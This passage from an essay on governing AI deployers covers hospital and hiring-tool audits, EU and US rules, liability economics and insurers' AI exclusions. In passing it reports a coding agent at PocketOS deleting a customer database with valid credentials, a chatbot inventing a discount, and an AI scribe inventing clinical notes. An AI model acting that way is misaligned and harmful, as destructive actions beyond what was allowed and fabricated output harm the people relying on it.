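Monitoring continues for as long as the tool is in use, because patients, record-keeping and the supplier's software all change. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review from June 2026, found that 16 of 19 published governance frameworks stress monitoring. If something goes wrong, the hospital should tell the supplier, since other customers may have the same problem. The hospital should also decide in advance what result would make it stop using the tool. By the time a fault shows up, staff may have dropped the procedure the tool replaced,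 so withdrawing the tool has its own risks.

### What the law requires of deployers

Few of these steps are legally required yet, and the requirements vary widely between jurisdictions. The EU's AI Act has the fullest list. Article 26 sets duties for deployers of high-risk systems, and Article 27 also requires some of those deployers to carry out an impact assessment. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes how an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

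In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI a year to put a set of minimum practices in place. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion.

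| Step | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | M-25-21, federal agencies | Local Law 144, New York employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the use and the people affected | Impact assessment by public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders, and life and health insurers | Impact assessment | The employer decides whether the law covers its tool |
| Test before use | Ensure that input data under the deployer's control suit the purpose; no accuracy test | Testing that reflects expected real conditions | Independent audit for race and sex bias |
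| Human check | Overseers with training and authority | Trained staff who can intervene; a route of appeal | Notice to applicants; no general duty to offer a human alternative |
| Monitor | Monitor use and keep logs for at least six months | Monitor continuously | Repeat the audit every year |
| Report | Tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents | List uses in a public inventory | Post a summary of the audit |
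| Withdraw | Suspend use if the system appears to present a risk | Stop using a tool that falls short of the minimum practices | No pass mark, so a bad result need not end the use |

The EU AI Act leaves accuracy mainly to the provider and does not require deployers to measure it on their own cases, which is the step that exposed the fault at Stanford. M-25-21 goes further by requiring agencies that cannot see a vendor's code or data to test the tool another way, for example by querying it and examining its answers. The EU's impact assessment requirement is also narrow. A city government that buys a hiring filter will have to write an assessment, but a private retailer that buys the same filter will not.

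Many tools may escape the EU's duties for even longer. Legal 500 says that the Act covers a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities face a stricter rule. An employer that installs a hiring filter in mid-2027 might therefore use it for years without having to meet any of the duties in Article 26.

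According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), organisations that use AI must already support the development of their staff's AI literacy, disclose deepfakes, and tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the literacy duty was previously stricter, requiring organisations to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The Digital Omnibus also helps deployers who want to test for bias by letting them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct it. Previously only providers of high-risk systems could do so.

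The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data. Canada has required its federal institutions to complete an algorithmic impact assessment since 2019, and Cen and Alur count 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation in its questionnaire. Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and forbids its discriminatory use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that requires deployers to have a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. In August 2025, its legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026.

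### What hospitals say they do

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year about their information technology, and since 2023 it has asked whether they test predictive models on their own data. Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* reports that 61% of the hospitals using these models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, and that richer hospitals were more likely to do so.

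Two analyses of the 2024 survey give different pictures. The US government's health technology office, ONC, reported that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, and that 79% monitored it after introduction. Those figures include hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, counted a hospital only if it had checked most or all of them:

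| Share of hospitals using predictive models, 2024 | ONC: at least some models | ONC: most or all models | Everson and colleagues: most or all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated for accuracy | 82% | 71% | 66% |
| Evaluated for bias | 74% | 57% | 53% |
| Monitored after introduction | 79% | 58% | 53% |

The last two columns probably differ in part because Everson and colleagues also included hospitals whose models run outside the electronic patient record. They found that 47% of hospitals did all three checks for most or all of their models and 33% did none of them that widely. Supporters of deployer-led assessment can cite the 82% and opponents the 47% from the same survey. The 47% is more relevant because patients benefit little from tests of models other than the one scoring them.

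Even 47% may be too high. Only about half of the hospitals replied, though the analysts weighted the answers to represent the rest. Nobody checked the replies or asked how thorough a test had been. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, yet among hospitals using predictive AI, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy, 18% about monitoring and 21% about bias. The share evaluating most or all of their models for bias did rise, from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, according to ONC.

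Large hospitals and members of hospital groups were more likely to report testing. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* points out that the hospitals serving the most vulnerable patients, including rural hospitals, test least. According to ONC, 86% of hospitals in a larger system used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Many hospitals that would struggle to test these tools have therefore not bought them yet, which limits the risk to their patients. This may not last, because generative AI has spread faster.

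In 2024, 32% of hospitals had a language model integrated with their patient records, and another 25% planned to within a year. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% used generative AI in 2025, and that 61% had it integrated with their records, almost double the 2024 figure. The most common use was ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Hospitals cannot validate these notes the way they validate a sepsis score, by checking which patients developed sepsis. A note can leave out one allergy and be right about everything else, so somebody has to compare it with the conversation to find the error.

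The hospitals that tested most were slower to adopt generative AI. Among hospitals that did all three checks for most of their predictive models, 40% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 40% planned to within a year. Among those that did only one, 61% already used it. Everson and colleagues draw attention to early adopters without complete safeguards. The pattern could mean that careful hospitals took longer to prepare, although the survey cannot show how they used the time.

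### New York's hiring audits

Local Law 144 provides a rarer kind of evidence because employers must publish the audit results. An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 does not require employers to reach that ratio.

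In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, as a job seeker would. The students searched in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, and spent up to half an hour on each site. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

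It would be wrong to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they say they use it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. They list seven possible explanations:

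1. The employer uses no such tool.
2. It does not know about the law.
3. It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
4. It is still looking for an auditor.
5. It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce legal risk.
6. It sends applicants the notice by email or post.
7. It has posted the documents where nobody can find them.

Some evidence helps distinguish between these explanations. Wright and colleagues asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, so the law changed its conduct without producing a test. The seventh explanation is supported by the students' experience, since they often failed to find a document after clicking through 17 or more pages, and the employers' replies revealed two more audits. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study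 had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, which supports the fifth explanation.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. That looks suspiciously good, because auditors in the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer whose audit showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer removed the report from its website and did not answer their questions. The audit found a possible fault, but the public record does not show whether the employer repaired the tool, dropped it or merely hid the result.

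Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took six people hundreds of hours because the city keeps no register and some employers overwrote old reports with new ones. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. The true gap is smaller than the difference between these figures because not all of that software makes or shapes decisions, but Gerchick and colleagues say it often relies on automated systems or AI.

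They also found that the audits measured bias poorly. Some used "test data" in ways the researchers considered problematic, some combined data without explanation, and many lacked the sex or ethnicity of a large share of applicants. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 men advance and 45 of 100 women do, giving women a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants don't state their sex, and 10 of them advance. If all 50 are women, the women's rate is 55 out of 150, or 37%, and the ratio falls to 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that tools that appear to pass could often be in violation once the missing applicants are counted.

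The measure can hide a real bias. The 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo gives a passing ratio of 0.96 if half of the favoured group advance, but a failing ratio of 0.79 if a tenth do. The law also limits audits to sex and ethnicity, leaving out age, disability and pregnancy. Employers may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous applicants.

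The city did little to correct any of this. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce the law, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary for its clients, reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that applicants had no grievances.

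The department had also reviewed 32 published audits and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential instances, though none has been proved and one employer may account for more than one. The number is still striking because these employers had all published something, and so had at least tried to comply. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

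Local Law 144 is therefore a poor test of whether employers would assess their tools under a well-run law, because it let them decide whether it applied to them, set no pass mark and relied on complaints that were mostly misdirected. It is a better test of the claim that a weak duty on deployers to assess their tools produces useful assessments. The public could find few assessments in New York, and most of the results in them were favourable.

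### Public agencies as deployers

New York City's government also deploys AI. In 2023 the State Comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing it between 2019 and 2022, using a sample that included the police, the education department and the children's services agency. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up. By April 2026 the city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative tools, set up a steering committee and begun a process for assessing risks. But it still had no complete inventory of the AI its agencies used, no consistent standards across the city and no formal way for residents to raise concerns. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

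The missing inventory affects every later step, because an agency cannot monitor or withdraw a tool that nobody has recorded. The city replied that it had listed a record number of algorithmic tools in its March 2026 annual report. That could reflect better reporting, wider use or both. Public agencies elsewhere have also lacked basic information about their tools. Kuehnert and colleagues cite an earlier study by Brauneis and Goodman, who sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies did not know what data their vendors had used for training or which facts about a person went into a decision.

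New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) calls for a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Laws passed in 2025 create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to analyse city agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and handle public complaints. Route Fifty reported around the start of September that the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further about the office's plans.

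## Why deployers may not act on what they know

A hospital that tests an AI tool pays for the test, while most of the benefit goes to its patients. An employer that checks a hiring filter for bias spends money to protect applicants, most of whom it will never hire. Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on someone other than whoever made the decision that caused it. The usual legal remedy is liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. The law can then leave safety decisions to the deployer, because careless ones will cost the deployer money.

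Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when this remedy is good enough. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which the Journal of Legal Studies published the following year, Shavell compared liability with safety rules that a public authority sets in advance. Four questions decide between them:

1. Who knows more about the risk, the people running it or the authority?
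2. Could those people pay in full for the harm they might do?
3. Would anyone sue them?
4. What does it cost to administer each system?

Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules as well. Choosing between liability and rules is not quite the same as choosing between deployers and a general governing body, because a sector regulator can also set rules in advance. But liability is the main way to leave the judgement with deployers and still give them a reason to exercise it, so the four questions show where that arrangement is likely to fail.

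### Who knows more

Liability works well when the person running a risk understands it best, because that person can choose precautions no authority would have thought of. Deployers largely meet this condition for errors that depend on context. For example, no authority could have told Michigan's hospitals to set their sepsis alarm at 14.

The law still has to turn that knowledge into care, and it has two ways of doing so. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it. Under the negligence rule, which is far more common, they pay only if they took less care than a court thinks they should have. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, shows that in a simple case both rules lead to the same result. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident does. The best level of care is the one that minimises

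*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

Under strict liability, the deployer bears both parts of this sum, so it minimises the total. Under negligence, the court sets the best level as its standard, and the deployer meets it to avoid paying *h*.

The negligence rule depends on the court knowing the best level of care. For an AI tool, a judge would have to decide how many local cases a hospital should have tested the tool on, whether it should have run the tool silently first, and how often it should have repeated the test. Since many hospitals skip such checks, a careless one could argue that it did no less than others. Shavell notes that when courts misjudge care, people take the wrong amount of it, sometimes too much.

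Negligence also does little to limit how widely a deployer uses a tool. Suppose software for drafting clinical notes saves a clinic $2 per note, even after the clinic pays a doctor to check each draft properly, but the errors that slip past a proper check do an average of $3 of harm per note. Society loses an average of $1 per note. But the clinic has taken due care and owes nothing, so it uses the software for every consultation. Strict liability would make it stop, because it would owe an average of $3 for every $2 it saved. Shavell says the same problem affects any conduct that courts would find hard to include in a standard of care.

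### Who can pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Shavell explored the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). "Judgment proof" is the legal term for someone who could not pay what a court might order.

Take a firm worth $50 million that uses AI in a way that carries a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of doing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million a year.

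If the disaster happens, however, the firm goes bankrupt after paying $50 million, so its expected liability is only

0.001 × $50 million = $50,000 a year.

A precaution that costs $300,000 a year and removes the risk entirely would save society $1 million, but it would save the firm only $50,000, so the firm rejects it. The firm would likewise reject any precaution that removes the risk for between $50,000 and $1 million, even though society would benefit. Liability alone would justify spending the $300,000 only if the firm were worth at least $300 million.

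The firm in this example may know its risk perfectly, so better local knowledge would not help. Shavell adds that such firms take on activities they should avoid, and gives the example of a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

The negligence rule reduces the problem because a firm that meets the standard of care is not liable. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $30,000 and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it saves the firm $25,000 in expected payments, so the firm rejects it. Under negligence, if a court would treat the precaution as due care, it saves the firm the full $50,000, so the firm accepts it. The firm would reject the $300,000 precaution under either rule.

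The firm will not insure itself voluntarily either, because 95% of the fair premium for full cover, $1 million a year, would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, if the insurer can see how careful owners are, those who dislike risk buy full insurance when their assets are above a certain level and none when their assets are below it.

Shavell lists several ways for governments to deal with this: minimum asset requirements for dangerous activities, liability for a richer party with some control over the poorer one, criminal penalties and safety regulation. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004) covers two of the remedies. If the law required the $50 million firm to buy full cover, its premium would be $1 million without the precaution and almost nothing with it, so it would spend the $300,000. This works only if the insurer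 can check that the precaution is in place.

Most harm from AI tools is far smaller than this. A hospital can usually pay for one missed heart attack, so in this respect liability gives it the right incentive. The limited-assets problem arises mainly with deliberate attacks, agents with wide access to other people's systems, and other uses where one failure can injure many people. Moving the liability to the developer helps only up to a point. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, describes the biggest developers as rich enough to cover many liabilities, but not necessarily an incident that does widespread economic or human harm. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insuring AI and so has an interest in the subject, puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, according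 to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

### Who gets sued

Liability influences a deployer only if victims sue. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell explains that injurers often escape lawsuits because victims cannot trace the harm to them, or because the harm is spread so widely that no single victim has enough reason to sue.

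People harmed by an AI tool may not know it. An applicant rejected by a biased filter sees only the rejection, and the patients that Epic's End-of-Life Index missed at Stanford could not have known that a tool had passed them over. Even victims who know may find that suing would cost more than they would recover. Shavell gives the example of a precaution that would certainly prevent a harm and costs a hundredth as much. If the harm is smaller than the cost of suing, nobody sues, and the injurer never takes the precaution.

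Patients harmed by a medical tool's errors may also be unable to prove that the hospital's carelessness caused the harm. At the alarm settings Wong and colleagues compared, the sepsis tool caught 60 of every 100 cases and missed 40. Suppose a hospital skipped a local test that would have raised the number caught to 70. Its carelessness harmed ten of the 40 patients whose cases were missed, but nobody can tell which ten. Each family can show only a one-in-four chance that the test would have helped. Courts normally ask whether carelessness was more likely than not to have caused the harm, so all 40 families would lose, except in the courts that award damages for a lost chance.

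Higher damages can make up for some of this. If an injurer has a probability *q* of having to pay, Shavell's formula sets damages at 1/*q* times the harm. If one wronged applicant in 20 wins, each winner would need to receive 20 times their loss. Collective claims, such as the one against Workday over its screening software, can also help by combining thousands of small injuries into one case.

The number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, produced with MIT and the AI insurer Testudo and cited in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The total since 2020 is still only a little over 700, although hundreds of US hospitals alone use the technology. The report concludes that organisations using other companies' AI tools carry most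 of the risk, but it also helps to sell Testudo's product.

A deployer has had to pay for its tool's mistake in at least one well-known case. According to PYMNTS, a judge ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its customer service chatbot had invented. The customer had everything a claimant needs, including a written record of the promise, a known defendant and a loss of a known amount, while a rejected job applicant has none of these.

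### What enforcement costs

Liability is cheaper to enforce than advance regulation because a regulator who checks compliance beforehand has to inspect careful and careless deployers alike, whereas a court looks only at cases in which harm has occurred. Shavell (2012) showed this for negligence in a stylised model. Having fewer cases also lets a court examine each one in more detail than an inspector could. If 1,000 hospitals use a tool and five of them hurt somebody through carelessness in a year, the court examines five hospitals and the regulator 1,000.

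According to Shavell (2008), lawsuits cost a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar a victim receives. Lawsuits also lose their advantage when every case depends on the same question. If 50 companies are sued over one model's tendency to take drastic shortcuts, each side in each case may need its own expert to study the model, while a single public body would need to study it only once.

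For deployers, the answers to the four questions therefore depend on the harm. Liability is a reasonable way to govern a hospital's triage mistakes if patients can find out about them. It is much less effective against a small bias in hiring, which victims rarely discover, and least effective against a disaster that would bankrupt the deployer. Shavell's 1983 model also supports combining liability with regulation, because regulators lack knowledge that the parties have, while the parties may escape paying for the harm.

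### When a rule for deployers lets developers off

In practice, a developer has already made some of the safety decisions before a deployer makes its own, and a rule for one company can change what the other does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), later published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, models this mathematically.

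The model has two players. One is the developer of a general-purpose model. The other is a "domain specialist" that adapts it to a particular use, such as a company making software for clinics, or a hospital that tunes a model itself. The game goes like this:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in the technology's performance and safety, or stays out.
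3. The specialist adds to both, or stays out.
4. The product earns revenue, which the two share. If either stayed out, both get nothing.

In the basic version, the revenue equals final performance plus final safety, each company takes half, and the cost of an investment is its square, so that each further improvement costs more than the last. If the developer reaches performance *a* and safety *s*, and the specialist brings them to *A* and *S*, the payoffs are

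developer: ½(*A* + *S*) − *a*² − *s*²

specialist: ½(*A* + *S*) − (*A* − *a*)² − (*S* − *s*)².

The specialist moves last, so its choice is worked out first. Each unit of safety brings the specialist half a unit of revenue, and adding an amount *d* costs *d*². The specialist therefore adds safety until the marginal cost, 2*d*, reaches ½, at *d* = 0.25. The developer knows that the specialist will add 0.25 however much the developer invests, so it makes the same calculation and also invests 0.25. By the same reasoning, each company invests 0.25 in performance. Final safety and final performance are both 0.5, and each company's payoff is 0.375.

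Now the regulator requires only the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.4. The product already reaches 0.5, but the rule lets the developer invest nothing in safety and rely on the specialist to bring it up to 0.4. The developer saves 0.25², or 0.0625, and loses 0.05 in revenue, which is half of the 0.1 drop in safety. The developer is better off, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

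The table shows this result and four others. The results for a floor on the developer alone and for a floor of 1.0 on the specialist alone follow from the same payoffs.

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer's safety investment | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.3875 | 0.2275 |
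| 0.4 | None | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.3525 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| None | 1.0 | About 0.16 | 1.0 | About 0.66 | About 0 |

With floors of 0.5 and 1.0, both companies earn more than they did without rules, although the rules only take choices away from them. A promise alone could not have achieved this. If the developer invested 0.5 in safety as agreed, the specialist would get a payoff of 0.5 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.4375 by adding the promised 0.5. The developer would be left with 0.3125, and because it foresees this, it does not invest the extra amount in the first place. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The rules assure each company that the other will do its part.

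The last row covers the case where the whole duty falls on deployers. A strict floor on the specialist alone raises safety to the same 1.0, but the developer then invests just enough to keep the specialist from giving up and takes nearly all the gains. Safety falls only when the floor is weak. In the basic game, it falls by at most a quarter, for floors between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved, so nothing changes.

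Laufer and colleagues prove that this is not a quirk of the chosen numbers. Their general version still has costs that rise with the square of the investment, but allows the two companies to have different costs, and lets work on safety make performance cheaper or more expensive. Write *c*ₐ and *c*ₛ for a company's cost of performance and of safety, *c*ₐₛ for the interaction between them, and *r*ₐ and *r*ₛ for what the market pays for each. Provided that both companies get some share of the revenue, and that for both of them

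*c*ₐₛ < min( √(*c*ₐ*c*ₛ), *c*ₐ*r*ₛ/*r*ₐ, *c*ₛ*r*ₐ/*r*ₛ ),

there is always some floor on the specialist alone, slightly below the safety level that the two would reach unregulated, which makes the product less safe. In words, the condition is that safety and performance do not get in each other's way so badly that a company would give up on one of them. The basic game satisfies it easily, because the interaction is zero and the three quantities on the right all equal 1. If the condition also holds for the size of *c*ₐₛ when it is negative, there are floors on both companies, a little above their unregulated levels, that improve safety and leave both of them better off.

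The rule still backfired in some simulations where the companies negotiated their revenue shares after hearing about it, instead of splitting the revenue equally. In a simpler game where safety was the only attribute, Laufer and colleagues found that the range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share of the revenue grows. The danger is therefore greatest where a powerful developer sells to specialists with little bargaining power.

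### How far to trust the model

The model describes how companies might react and does not estimate how they have reacted. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer points out that it does not measure any existing law or help a government choose between liability, audits and taxes. The theorem about weak rules on deployers does not apply to New York's Local Law 144, which binds only employers but sets no floor because it has no pass mark.

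The formal results cover one developer and one specialist. Laufer and colleagues leave open what happens when several specialists compete in the same field or several developers compete for specialists' business. A specialist who can switch developers may be able to punish one that stops investing in safety.

The model also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can add to. Laufer's article makes this look doubtful. In its example of software that summarises doctors' notes, the developer handles training, general evaluation and safeguards, while the software company handles clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. The software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. If it cannot do the developer's work at a reasonable cost, a developer that stops doing its share risks losing the customer, and has less to gain by holding back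 than the basic game suggests.

The most important assumption is that buyers pay for safety. In the basic game, a unit of safety earns as much as a unit of performance. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, describes how Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956, as part of a safety campaign that Robert McNamara championed. The campaign did not give Ford an edge over its rivals, and Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." If buyers pay nothing for safety, companies invest nothing in it without rules, so a floor on deployers alone cannot make matters worse and would raise safety from zero to whatever the floor required. The argument against regulating only deployers is therefore weaker in markets that reward safety less, which are also the markets that most need regulation.

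### Customers, contracts and professional duty

Supporters of leaving AI risk to deployers can reply that companies care about more than lawsuits and fines, because a company that hurts its customers will lose them. Shavell agrees that if customers had perfect knowledge of a product's risks, they would pay less for dangerous products, and sellers would take the right amount of care without any liability. PocketOS, which lost its own database, had a strong reason to choose its next coding agent carefully. The argument is weaker when the person at risk does not choose the tool. Job applicants do not pick the employer's software, and emergency patients do not compare hospitals by the accuracy of their triage aids.

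A hospital can also use its contract to ask the supplier for a warranty, or for a promise to pay if the tool falls short of an agreed level of accuracy. In the Laufer model, a contract that bound both companies to the higher levels of safety would have the same effect as the two floors. Laufer and colleagues suggest that their equal split of revenue is not the best contract available. But someone must be able to verify the promise, and vendors often withhold the necessary details, as they did in the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets. A small clinic probably has little power to make a large supplier accept special terms.

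In medicine, the best reason to expect deployers to act on what they know is professional duty. Doctors answer to licensing bodies, malpractice law and their own sense of what they owe a patient, even when their hospital would save money by skipping a test. But this covers only some deployers, since nobody needs a licence to screen job applications or to give a coding agent access to a customer database.

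Malpractice law also depends on a professional still making the decision. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* considers a case in which an AI scribe invents an important note from a consultation and the patient dies of a misdiagnosis as a result. If the physician read the note and missed the error, this is an ordinary malpractice claim, and the physician's professional insurance should pay. If the note automatically filled in a prescription order or triggered triage without anybody reading it, it is less clear that this insurance should pay. So the more work a hospital hands over to the software, the less it can rely on malpractice law to settle who was responsible.

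### What insurers have done

Insurers could make up for several of these weaknesses. They can pay when the deployer can't, and they can charge careless customers more. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how this can work. Companies adopt better practices to get lower premiums, those practices become cheaper and turn into industry standards, and more companies then feel able to use the technology. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base their specialised AI policies on simulation tests of how likely a system is to make errors, which amounts to an outside audit.

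The effect of insurance on care depends on what the insurer can see. Shavell found that if insurers can link premiums to precautions, customers with full cover take the right amount of care. If they cannot, insurance can make customers more careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. An insurer could check whether a hospital ran a tool silently for two months before using it, but would have much more trouble checking whether tired doctors still read the tool's output at three in the morning.

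Until recently, most insurers had not decided what to do about AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it. Insurers began to change this in late 2025. That November, the Financial Times reported that major insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from policies that protect company directors from personal liability and policies that cover professional mistakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

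In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, the part of the data company Verisk that writes the standard forms most American insurers use, released three optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance. This is the basic policy that covers a business when it injures people or damages property. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of the exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from a company's products and completed work.

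Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W. R. Berkley had filed to adopt these forms or their own versions. A review of filings with state regulators found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. Rosanes (2026) adds in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no admitted (state-approved) product replaces the lost cover.

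These numbers probably overstate how many deployers have lost insurance, because they come from filings, which only allow an insurer to use an exclusion. Hindustan Times reports that AIG and Chubb can use Verisk's forms in future, and AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that the rise in filings is likely a prelude to wider use of the exclusions.

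Some exclusions go much further than Verisk's. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion excludes any claim arising from the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. National Law Review, which quotes the clause, notes that such broad wording could also hurt the insurer. The clause may apply to predictive text and clinical software that hospitals have used for years, and courts interpret ambiguous exclusions in the customer's favour.

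Other insurers moved in the opposite direction. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers now state explicitly that they cover security failures caused by AI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that the specialist insurer CFC is adding AI to its technology, professional and cyber policies. The broker Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026 the professional liability market moved away from policies that don't mention AI, towards either explicit cover or complete exclusion. In 2025, Lloyd's of London introduced a product for losses caused by answers that AI makes up, and Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million.

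Insurance cover for AI claims is often small. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that would pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. It also uses the PocketOS deletion to show how a claim might fail altogether. Cyber policies usually assume that an intruder broke in, but PocketOS's own agent deleted the database using valid credentials, so there may have been no insured event. *Artificial Insurance*, an academic study, finds that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave organisations exposed to significant harms specific to AI.

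Munich Re's limit is one two-thousandth of the $100 billion catastrophe that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company imagines. George Lewin-Smith, the head of Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers don't offer it partly because one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. EconoFact, an online publication by economists, compares AI insurance with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers had little data on past losses, the risks changed quickly, and checking a customer's precautions required technical expertise and intrusive access to its systems.

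Insurance may still give deployers a reason to be careful as the market develops. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted on the exclusion. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could in some circumstances refuse to protect a company's directors if staff had reported a safety problem internally. That would give directors a strong reason to fix problems they know about, but it might also give them a reason to prefer that problems go unrecorded.

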